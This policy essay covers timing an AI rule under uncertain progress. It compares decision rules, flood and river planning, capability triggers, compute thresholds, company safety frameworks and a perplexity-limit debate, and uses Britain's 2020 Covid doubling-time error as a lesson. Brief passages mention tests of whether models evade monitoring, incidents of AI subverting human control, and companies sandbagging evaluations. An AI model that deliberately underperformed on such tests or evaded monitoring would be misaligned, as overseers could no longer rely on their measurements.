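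In the illustrative case, suppose all parties agree that the probability of arrival is between 20% and 60% for month 18 (the fast trend) and at most 20% for month 120 (the slow scenario), with the rest on month 35. For both options, the worst distribution puts 60% on month 18 and 20% on month 120. The expected cost is then about 36 for starting now and 61 for waiting, so the government starts now even though the slow scenario is included. It would still start now however high the ceiling on month 120 was, as long as everyone gave the fast trend at least 20%. Limiting the slow scenario's probability therefore greatly reduces its effect on the choice.

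The parties may not agree on the limits of a probability range either, but a range is easier to agree on than a single number. A campaigner who thinks the fast trend is 60% likely and an official who thinks it is 25% likely can both accept 20% as the lower limit.

### Info-gap and its critic

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed info-gap decision theory and presented it in a 2001 book. The analyst starts with a best estimate and an acceptable result. For each option, the analyst then measures how far off the estimate could be, in either direction, before the result might become unacceptable. That distance is the option's robustness, and the analyst chooses the most robust option.

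Suppose the government estimates that the trend will arrive in month 25, the median in the illustrative case, and will accept a cost of up to 48. Starting now keeps the cost within that limit if the trend arrives between months 12 and 72. Its robustness is 13 months, the distance from the estimate to the nearer end of that range. Waiting keeps the cost within the limit if the trend arrives between months 24 and 84, so its robustness is one month. Starting now is more robust, so the government chooses it, without needing probabilities or a list of scenarios.

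Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has been the main critic of info-gap. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) and other papers, he argues that it is a form of Wald's maximin applied only to the neighbourhood of a guess. If the uncertainty is severe, the guess may be far from the truth, and checking values near it reveals little about the futures that matter. In the example, the calculation for starting now covers months 12 to 38 but not month 120. Moving the estimate past month 48 reverses the choice, so the choice depends on the estimate, although the method is meant for people who don't trust their estimates.

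Ben-Haim replies that info-gap sets no limit on how wrong the estimate might be, while maximin requires the analyst to specify the worst case in advance. He also values the method for showing how much robustness a decision-maker gives up by demanding a better result. For example, if the government will accept a cost of only 20, the robustness of starting now falls from 13 months to 6. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim's reply doesn't make up for a poor estimate. Info-gap is useful for testing how far off a reasonable estimate can be, such as a starting level that is probably right to within a factor of two. It is a weak guide when forecasters disagree about whether growth will continue at all.

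### Robust decision making, step by step

Instead of a formula that picks a winner, Lempert and colleagues propose a procedure for finding out where each option fails. They call an option robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. A future is plausible if no available information refutes it. The procedure runs as follows:

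1. The parties list the options, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures by which they will judge results, and the possible relationships that connect these.
2. A computer model generates many futures, from hundreds to millions, and calculates how each option does in each one.
3. The analysts search for futures in which an option has a large regret and look for what those futures have in common.
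4. The parties change the option to cover its weak points, or think of a new one, and repeat the search.
5. They compare the options that remain and judge which of the remaining weaknesses they can accept.

Suppose the parties in the illustrative case would accept a regret of up to 24 early months, and use the arrival dates from the earlier calculations.

| Future | Arrival month | Regret of starting now | Regret of waiting 12 months |
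|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated trend | 9.5 | 0 | 48 |
| Fast trend, starting level 32 to 128 hours | 14 to 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Fast trend, 80% success rate | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Slow trend, starting level 128 hours | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Slow trend, starting level 64 hours | 35 | 11 | 4 |
| Slow trend, starting level 32 hours | 42 | 18 | 6 |
| Slow trend, compute slowdown | 57 | 33 | 21 |
| Slow trend, 80% success rate | 59 | 35 | 23 |

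Waiting fails whenever the capability arrives before month 30. Starting now fails only if it arrives after month 48, which would take the slow trend plus something else, such as a compute slowdown or a stricter success rate. Step 4 is to fix that weakness. If the government could finish the rule and hold it in reserve at a quarter of the early cost, the regrets of 33 and 35 would fall to about 8 and 9. Even if the capability arrived in month 120, the regret would be only 24, just within the limit. The practical question is then how much it costs to hold a finished rule in reserve, perhaps until a measurement triggers it, rather than when the capability will arrive.

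Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful futures because omitting an important one is a worse mistake than including an irrelevant one. That advice would be dangerous under strict minimax regret, where a single far-fetched future can reverse the choice. Their procedure is safer because people examine any future that changes the choice and can reject it. The parties still have to agree on what counts as acceptable. For example, with a limit of 10 instead of 24, both options would fail if the slow trend came with a compute slowdown or an 80% success rate.

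### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that a rational person can express any uncertainty as a probability, revise it as evidence arrives, and choose the option with the best expected result. Their main objection to the other rules is that they ignore information. Minimax regret, for example, gives arrival in month 120 the same weight whether its probability is 1% or 40%. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months made a very slow trend less likely without ruling it out, so it would not have changed the choice under minimax regret.

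Bayesians add that every choice implies beliefs about the probabilities anyway. Wald himself proved that, under broad conditions, any strategy that isn't plainly inferior to another is the best one for some set of probabilities, or close to it. In the illustrative case, waiting avoids 12 early months if the trend arrives after month 36 and adds 12 late months if it arrives before month 24. Because a late month counts as four times as bad as an early one, a government that waits is acting as if late arrival were more than four times as likely as early arrival, ignoring the dates in between. A Bayesian would say the government should admit that belief and defend it.

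Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people who follow rules like Gilboa and Schmeidler's may refuse free information or make plans that they later abandon. Defenders of these rules answer that planners can anticipate their own later choices, and that some inconsistency is acceptable if it avoids inventing probabilities.

The complaint about lost information is correct for maximin and minimax regret, so a government that knows something about the probabilities should not use either alone. The complaint is weaker against sets of probabilities, because new evidence can remove distributions from the set. Lempert and colleagues also allow probabilities, but only after the search has narrowed the question to a few uncertainties. The analyst can then calculate how far the probabilities would have to change to reverse the choice. The four-to-one ratio is one such threshold.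 People who would never agree on a distribution for the arrival date may well agree that the odds of a late arrival are far below four to one, which is enough agreement to start work.

Manski argues more broadly that weak assumptions can win wide agreement more easily than strong ones. A conclusion that holds under weak assumptions is therefore more useful to a divided public than a more precise one that depends on a disputed prior. This argument helps less when the weak assumptions don't settle the choice, because someone then has to make the contested judgement.

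### The Colorado River

Water planners have used robust decision making on a large scale. The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 the seven states that share it and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began studying whether the river could meet demand until 2060. Nobody knew how much climate change would reduce its flow, so the planners considered 23,508 futures instead of choosing one projection. They produced these by combining historical records, evidence about the distant past and climate models with six scenarios for demand and two for how the river's dams would operate.

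The analysts simulated the existing system in every future and looked for those in which it failed. One aim was to keep the water level in Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, above 1,000 feet. The system risked missing this target when the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also had an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The historical record included such conditions, so planners could take the danger seriously without believing any climate model.

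They then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. In futures with declining supply, the two most effective packages cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. One of these contained every measure, including some that particular groups found unacceptable. The package that most groups supported was cheaper but protected the lake less. No package did best everywhere. The states went ahead with the measures that appeared worthwhile across the packages. A follow-up analysis found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30% or more, none of the packages was likely to be enough, and the region would need more drastic steps such as new pricing. Planners could use this result without agreeing on the exact probability, because they only had to judge whether it was above or below 30%.

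The approach has since become part of official rule-making. In a January 2026 draft of new operating rules for the river's reservoirs, the Bureau of Reclamation wrote that scientists have no consensus on how to assign probabilities to future flows, and it used a method that doesn't require them. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes testing each proposed set of rules for how widely it meets its goals and which flows make it fail. For the final version, the modellers ran each proposal on 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software the planners use.

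The method has not ended the political dispute. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports that the draft came out without a deal among the seven states. Some experts said that the proposed cuts were too small in some scenarios and that the flow estimates didn't allow for climate change making water scarcer in the future. The second complaint is another form of the month-120 problem, because a proposal can look robust if the test leaves out the driest futures.

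### Applications to AI policy

Recent work on AI has mostly adopted the general approach of these methods without doing the calculations. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2026, advise governments to prepare for advanced AI as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They separate policies that make sense on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, from those that make sense only if powerful AI is near, such as strict safety requirements. The rule in the illustrative case is in the second group.

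Sarma and colleagues also examine the common argument that governments should assume short timelines because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. They accept that being unprepared could do severe harm, but point out that the argument could justify almost any amount of spending. They also note that the harm from excessive precaution is diffuse and hard to measure, since nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. They still advise assuming the shorter plausible timeline when building the capacity to detect dangerous abilities, because an unneeded testing team is cheap. A binding rule has larger early costs, so the same reasoning supports it less strongly.

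*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, goes further and suggests generating thousands of AI scenarios and designing policies that do well in nearly all of them. This would be harder for AI than for a river, because water planners have a detailed model of their dams and a century of flow records, while forecasts from models of AI progress have shifted by years within months. A thousand runs of one such model could all contain the same mistake, so the scenarios would have to come from competing models.

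Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates regret for a regulator that decides how an AI company must divide its computing power among research on more capable systems, safety research and customers during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The regulator doesn't know how well safety research works and assigns no probabilities to the possibilities, so it picks fixed shares by minimax regret. Among the fixed shares that Gan tested, committing before the answer is known does almost as well as choosing after it is known. The exception is when safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which changes the losses from each division and makes it worth learning more before committing.

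Gan avoids the menu problem by comparing the chosen shares with the best shares from the same list. The other weakness remains because the result covers only the versions of safety research that Gan included. The danger levels are also assumptions. In one scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and spending more on safety early, at customers' expense, lowers that chance to 51%. In another, it falls from 25% to 14%. The same policy helps in both, so a regulator who can't decide whether the risk is 75% or 25% could still adopt it.

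## Can a rule depend on a measurement instead of a date?

A government that can't settle on a date can prepare a rule that takes effect when a measurement reaches a set level, called a **trigger**. In the illustrative case, a trigger saves a great deal if AI progress stalls, a little if time horizons double every seven months, and nothing if they double every 3.6 months. A trigger needs a test that still works at the chosen level, and in 2026 METR's best-known test stopped giving reliable results for time horizons above 16 hours.

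### Flood defences and adaptive pathways

Flood planners have faced the same problem for decades. A barrier takes many years to build, nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, and building too much too early wastes money. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method that grew out of Dutch water management. Planners work out the conditions in which each measure would stop working. A dike might be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, for example. They then list the measures that could follow it, and choose what to monitor and which reading should start work on the next one. Climate scenarios differ on when the sea will have risen by 50 centimetres, but the dike becomes too low at the same level in every scenario. Planners can therefore agree on the order of the measures without agreeing on when each will be needed.

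The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan (2012) uses a similar approach for London. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and if these change faster than expected, it moves its decision dates. In 2023, after its first full review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also has to choose a successor to the barrier by 2040 so that the new defence is working by 2070.

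The wrong indicator can cause a false alarm. The Thames Barrier becomes less reliable if it closes more than about 50 times a year, but the number of closures alone is a poor trigger for replacing it. In the very wet winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times, mostly because the river was in flood. The sea had hardly risen, so anyone relying on that count alone might have started on a new barrier decades early.

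Sea level suits triggers because it rises slowly, tide gauges measure it accurately, and nobody profits from a false reading. AI time horizons rise quickly, they are hard to measure accurately, and some people can profit from a false reading.

### Setting the trigger level

The **activation time**, A, is the number of months a prepared rule needs to come into force after the trigger goes off. The **measurement delay**, D, is the number of months between AI systems reaching a level and the government learning about it. The best time horizon keeps growing during both periods, by a factor of 2^((A + D)/T) in total, where T is the doubling time. The rule is on time if the horizon has only just reached the capability threshold H* at the end of them, so

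trigger level × 2^((A + D)/T) = H*

trigger level = H* × 2^(−(A + D)/T)

In the illustrative case, suppose activation takes six months and the measurement arrives three months late. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 2.5 times in those nine months. The trigger level is then 2,048 × 2^(−2.5), or about 362 hours, which is nine weeks of full-time work for one person.

| Doubling time | Trigger level |
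|---|---|
| 1.9 months (the accelerated trend) | 77 hours |
| 3.6 months | 362 hours |
| 5 months | 588 hours |
| 7 months | 840 hours |

The government still has to assume a doubling time, but a wrong assumption does less harm than it would if the rule had a fixed date, because only 2.5 of the five remaining doublings come after the trigger. If the government assumes 3.6 months and the true figure is seven, a finished rule with a 362-hour trigger comes into force 8.5 months early. A rule with a fixed date based on the same assumption would come into force 17 months early.

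Under the accelerated trend, the trigger level is barely above today's 64 hours, so the government would have to activate the rule almost immediately.

The formula also assumes that difficulty rises evenly between the trigger and the threshold. If a flat stretch like the one Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes lay above 362 hours, the last 2.5 doublings could take much less than nine months.

### What the trigger saves

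A trigger can only activate a rule that already exists. Suppose preparation (drafting, passing the law and building the enforcement body) takes 18 of the 24 months of lead time. If the government begins in December 2026, the rule is ready in month 18 and can be in force in month 24 at the earliest.

| Doubling time | Results show 362 hours | Rule in force | Trend reaches 2,048 hours | With the trigger | Without it (in force in month 24) |
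|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 months | month 8 | month 24 | month 9.5 | 14.5 months late | 14.5 months late |
| 3.6 months | month 12 | month 24 | month 18 | 6 months late | 6 months late |
| 5 months | month 15.5 | month 24 | month 25 | 1 month early | 1 month early |
| 7 months | month 20.5 | month 26.5 | month 35 | 8.5 months early | 11 months early |
| 24 months | month 63 | month 69 | month 120 | 51 months early | 96 months early |
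| Progress stalls below 362 hours | never | never | never | never in force | in force but never needed |

If the doubling time is six months or less, the results arrive before the preparation ends, so the trigger changes the date only if the doubling time is longer than six months. Under the earlier distribution, the chance of that is about 25%.

On the fast trend, the trigger is met in month 12 but the rule isn't ready until month 18, and preparation accounts for all six months of the delay. Starting preparation later would make the rule even later. A trigger is therefore a reason to start preparing now, since it removes most of the harm of being wrong about a stall.

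A cruder policy could fill the gap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already make companies slow down with very little set-up time, although preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those companies use only internally.

If the trend is slow, the government can also improve the rule's timing by updating the trigger level. By the time the horizon reaches 362 hours, the government will have 17 months of new data on how fast the horizon is growing. If the doubling time appears to be seven months, it can raise the trigger to 840 hours and bring the rule into force on time. Companies would press for a higher trigger whatever the data showed, so the law should state which measurements justify raising it.

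### When the test runs out of hard tasks

In May 2026, METR published a time horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A trigger at 362 hours would be 4.5 doublings above that limit.

Most benchmarks fail by levelling off. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which scores can't get much above 93% because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. A time-horizon test instead becomes imprecise, because it needs some tasks that the system can do and some that it can't. When the system starts solving the hardest tasks, the test can't establish an upper limit on its ability, and the confidence interval widens enormously. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from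 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

The final interval for that system, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. A government with such a measurement could not have determined when a 12-hour trigger was reached to within 13 months at the fast rate, or 25 months at the slow rate.

METR has since added longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a week. A test for a 362-hour trigger needs tasks several times longer. According to Lee, METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 362-hour task would cost about $18,000. Timing four people on each of 20 such tasks would cost about $1.4 million, which a government could easily afford. Finding 80 experienced programmers who will each give up nine weeks is harder than paying them. The work would also take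 months, so it should be done during the 18 months of preparation.

### Late results, hidden models and gaming

The three-month measurement delay is realistic for public models. METR launches about 1,000 runs per system and then checks them for cheating, which takes at least one to two weeks. It may not start as soon as a model comes out. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR added its horizon in February 2026.

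Models that companies use only internally are a bigger problem, since a rule on automated AI research is mostly about them. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that Anthropic uses its most capable system internally and has not released it. If a company uses a system for six months before releasing it, D rises from three months to nine, and the trigger level falls from 362 hours to 114. Access to internal models may not be enough either. METR found that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to put it together.

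Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its own risk teams. Both steps are voluntary, so the company could withdraw them just when a measurement was about to trigger a rule.

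Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a longer list that includes the time researchers spend on different activities, the share of research spending that goes on capital, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. They advise governments to build systems for confidential reporting, since companies won't publish some of these figures. They think no single measure is enough. For example, a rise in AI use for high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI-written work were also rising. For a rule on automated research, such data would measure the danger more directly than a horizon on test tasks, which Naam thinks greatly exaggerates what AI does inside companies. But no one has a long record of this data from which to choose a trigger level.

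If a test score triggers a costly rule, companies have a reason to score badly. A company can give testers a version that performs poorly, or test a model without the tools that make it most capable. Evaluators can guard against this if they control the test set-up, but they can't make a company submit a model it hasn't disclosed.

### False alarms

Suppose each measurement has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. A system with a true horizon of 256 hours, half a doubling below the 362-hour trigger, then has a 16% chance of scoring above it. If four companies each have such a system, the chance of at least one false alarm is 50%.

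Half a doubling is only about two months of progress at the fast rate and three and a half at the slow one. Waiting for another company's system to confirm the result could easily take three months. A government that is more worried about acting too late than too early is better off acting on one good measurement than waiting for confirmation.

Repeated measurement doesn't remove errors that affect every system. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for systematic errors in the human timings equals about four months of progress at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. The government can allow for this by setting the trigger lower, but the rule would then take effect early more often.

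### Adding a latest date

A rule that depends on a capability trigger may never take effect if nobody can measure whether the trigger has been reached. Setting a latest date solves this problem, but the rule then takes effect even if progress has stalled, which is when the trigger is most useful. It would be better for the rule to take effect on the latest date unless an independent body certifies that the best systems, including internal ones, are still below the trigger level. Companies that wanted a postponement would then have to help produce the evidence.

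In its 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission planned to start the AI Act's high-risk rules 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the Council dropped this trigger and kept the latest dates. Firms can plan more easily for fixed dates, but the rules are now due to start even if the standards aren't ready.

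### Compute thresholds and review clauses

The triggers already in law mostly measure computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

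Compute is useful because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so the measurement delay D in the trigger formula can be negative. If a company reports a planned run five months before the model is ready for use, D is −5, and a rule that takes six months to activate would take effect only one month after the model is ready.

Compute thresholds are weak because compute has become a poor guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Companies now get much of their models' ability from later stages, and from methods such as training on another model's outputs, which the legal definitions often don't count.

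Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by two-thirds every year, a threshold that matched an ability in 2024 is nine times too high in 2026. US export limits on computers went out of date in a similar way in the 1990s.

This matters for California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, counting later training as well as the original run. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations. SB 53 may therefore not require a published report on some of the world's most capable models, although Anthropic keeps its company-wide duties if it has trained any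 model above the threshold.

Both laws have a way to correct their thresholds. The Commission can change the EU's figure with a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. At the fast rate, horizons double 3.3 times between annual reviews, and a new bill would take months more. The EU's clause is the better model for a trigger, because officials can use it about as quickly as the technology changes.

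### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set their own triggers in published safety frameworks, which list the levels of ability at which each company promises stronger safeguards. These triggers use more direct measures of ability than those in the laws, and the companies can test models before release.

AI companies have also applied safeguards when their measurements were too poor to show whether the safeguards were needed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that it had. Two months later OpenAI did the same for biological risk with its ChatGPT agent.

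A government could copy this by setting the rule to take effect when the upper end of the confidence interval passes the trigger level. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end was 66 hours and the central estimate was 12 hours, so the rule would have taken effect about nine months sooner at the fast rate, or 17 months sooner at the slow rate, than if it had used the central estimate. The earlier start would be expensive for companies, but it would give them a reason to pay for better tests.

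It can be hard to tell whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's provision on the pace of research applies when progress is twice as fast as before, and METR estimated that it was about twice as fast, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

Companies also write, interpret and revise these thresholds themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition could therefore weaken safeguards just as companies are releasing high-risk systems.

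### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

A limit that several companies share would reduce that pressure. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals for slowing development, and how hard it is to get every developer to agree on one. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist made a new proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that companies should measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Companies usually work with its logarithm, called pretraining loss, and lower is better.

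*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the logarithm falls to about 0.68–0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can monitor AI well enough. They would show this by reaching a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

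A limit on text-prediction loss works like a trigger that halts development instead of starting a rule. Unlike METR's suite, text prediction doesn't run out of hard tasks. But nobody knows how to convert a loss of 0.7 into a time horizon, so the government in the illustrative case couldn't use the loss to tell when systems were near 2,048 hours.

A model's average loss per token also depends on how its company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each one easier to predict. If a text has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.9, its total loss is 900. If another company's model predicts the text equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens, its average loss is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think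 a third party could easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The most serious is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures, which measure ability on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

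| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, by Lee's figures, time horizons grew about ninetyfold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on it would catch more progress now than it would have in 2024.

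Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. Companies could easily make their loss look worse while keeping their models just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could still be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training data.

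A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A Chinese news report on his post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, but the GPT-4.5 comparison uses OpenAI's own loss figures, and Pachocki also lists advances outside pretraining as a weakness.

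Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first step that others could improve. Their main worry is that research would continue while the limit was in place, so companies would build up progress they had not yet used. In the illustrative case, suppose companies held their models at 256 hours for a year while research went on at the fast rate. If they then used everything they had learned, the next model could reach about 2,600 hours, passing the 362-hour trigger and the capability threshold in one step. A regulator that relies on a trigger therefore needs to track research progress too.

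Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: an ability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026) agrees that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Several measures are harder to game than one, but companies would have to agree on a level for each and on what happens when the results conflict.

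Kaplan links these measures to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. In the illustrative case, a three-month wait would cancel the measurement delay, because evaluators could finish their tests before the model could speed up research. The trigger level would rise from 362 hours to 645, and the rule would be less likely to take effect too early. The government would still need people inside the company to confirm that no one was using the model during the wait.

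## What happened when growth was faster than governments believed?

In March 2020 the British government's scientific advisers thought that Covid-19 cases were doubling every five to seven days. They were actually doubling every three or four, and the lockdown probably came too late to save thousands of people. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of computers above a fixed performance level, and ordinary machines kept exceeding it. Both policies depended on an exponential trend, as a rule on automated AI research would.

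### The British estimate

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers on the epidemic, thought on 16 March that cases might be doubling every five to six days, according to *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020). It estimated 5,000 to 10,000 new infections a day, with "great uncertainty". That evening the prime minister, Boris Johnson, gave the public the same doubling time, according to a transcript by Rev (2020). He asked people to avoid pubs, restaurants and, if possible, the office, but did not yet close anything. Two days later SAGE still considered a doubling time of five to seven days reasonable, according to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020).

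The advisers already knew that they had misjudged the size of the epidemic. According to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), they concluded on 13 March that they had missed cases because their data arrived five to seven days late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the true number as several times higher than earlier estimates. SAGE therefore corrected its estimate of current cases, which a forecaster of AI progress would call the starting level, but did not change its estimate of the doubling time.

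### Why the data misled

From 13 March 2020, Britain told people with Covid symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital treatment. Missing most infections doesn't by itself distort the doubling time, just as the same percentage error in every AI time-horizon estimate doesn't. But if tests find a falling share of infections, the count grows more slowly than infections do. If infections double every three days while the share detected halves over six days, then in six days infections rise fourfold but the count only doubles, so the doubling time looks like six days.

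The delay between infection and a confirmed case caused a different error. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that outside Singapore, people reached hospital on average at least nine days after infection. Test results took longer still. So the cases that officials counted on 16 March came from infections around 7 March or earlier. Over those nine days, the epidemic would have grown by a factor of 2.8 if the doubling time was six days, and by a factor of eight if it was three. If it was three, anyone who believed it was six would also have thought the epidemic was about a third of its actual size.

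The slower figure came mostly from early studies with little data on the outbreak in China. Pellis and colleagues instead compared European countries before strict measures began. Confirmed cases doubled every three days on average, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days. They also found that Italian hospital and intensive care admissions, which depend less on how many people a country tests, doubled every two to three days.

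A doubling time of three days may be slightly too short for Britain. Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College modeller who sat on SAGE, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the doubling time in mid-March 2020 was 3.7 to 4.2 days, and that his team's modelling at the time had covered that range. On these figures, SAGE's estimate was 1.2 to 2.3 times too long.

### How the error shortened the time left

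On 18 March the chief medical officer sent the prime minister a paper on London (summarised in UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). London had 800 intensive care beds, and Covid-19 patients already occupied just over 100. With patient numbers doubling every five days, the beds would be full after three doublings, or 15 days. The paper used the arrival-date formula, with the number of beds as the threshold.

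| Doubling time | London's beds full | Growth during a 9-day delay | Growth in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2 April | 3.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 4 days | 30 March | 4.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 3 days | 27 March | 8-fold | 5-fold |

Measures take two to three weeks to reduce intensive care admissions, according to *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) by SPI-M-O, the modelling group that reported to SAGE. New restrictions on 18 March would have begun to reduce admissions on 1 April at the earliest. That was one day before beds would have run out if cases doubled every five days, but five days after if they doubled every three days. At the faster rate, 20% more beds would have delayed the shortage by less than a day.

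The estimate changed within a week. On 20 March Pellis and colleagues showed the modelling group their three-day figure, and a team at Public Health England, the national health agency, independently reported the same. The group concluded that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days and that London would very likely run out of beds by the end of the month, whatever the government did. The government closed pubs and restaurants that day. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) records that on 23 March SAGE put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days. Johnson announced the lockdown the same day. Two days later the UK government's *Planning assumptions for the UK RWC scenario* (2020) used a doubling time of 3.3 days.

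Pellis and colleagues believe their work provided key evidence for these decisions, though they acknowledge that pressure for a lockdown was already growing. The wrong doubling time was only one cause of the delay. SAGE had advised the government on 16 March to introduce more measures as soon as possible, because it feared that hospitals would run out of intensive care beds.

### The Inquiry's estimate of 23,000 deaths

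In November 2025 the Inquiry published its findings on how the government made these decisions. Its chair, Heather Hallett, summarised them as "too little, too late". In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, she says the evidence suggests that deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 would have been 48% lower, or about 23,000 fewer, if the lockdown had begun a week before 23 March.

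In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock and colleagues (2021) estimated that 48,600 people in England died in the first wave. Their model suggests that 25,600 would have died if the lockdown had come a week earlier (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), and 132,800 if it had come a week later. The harm from delay therefore grew with each week, as a further week would have caused about 84,000 more deaths, more than three times as many as locking down a week earlier would have prevented.

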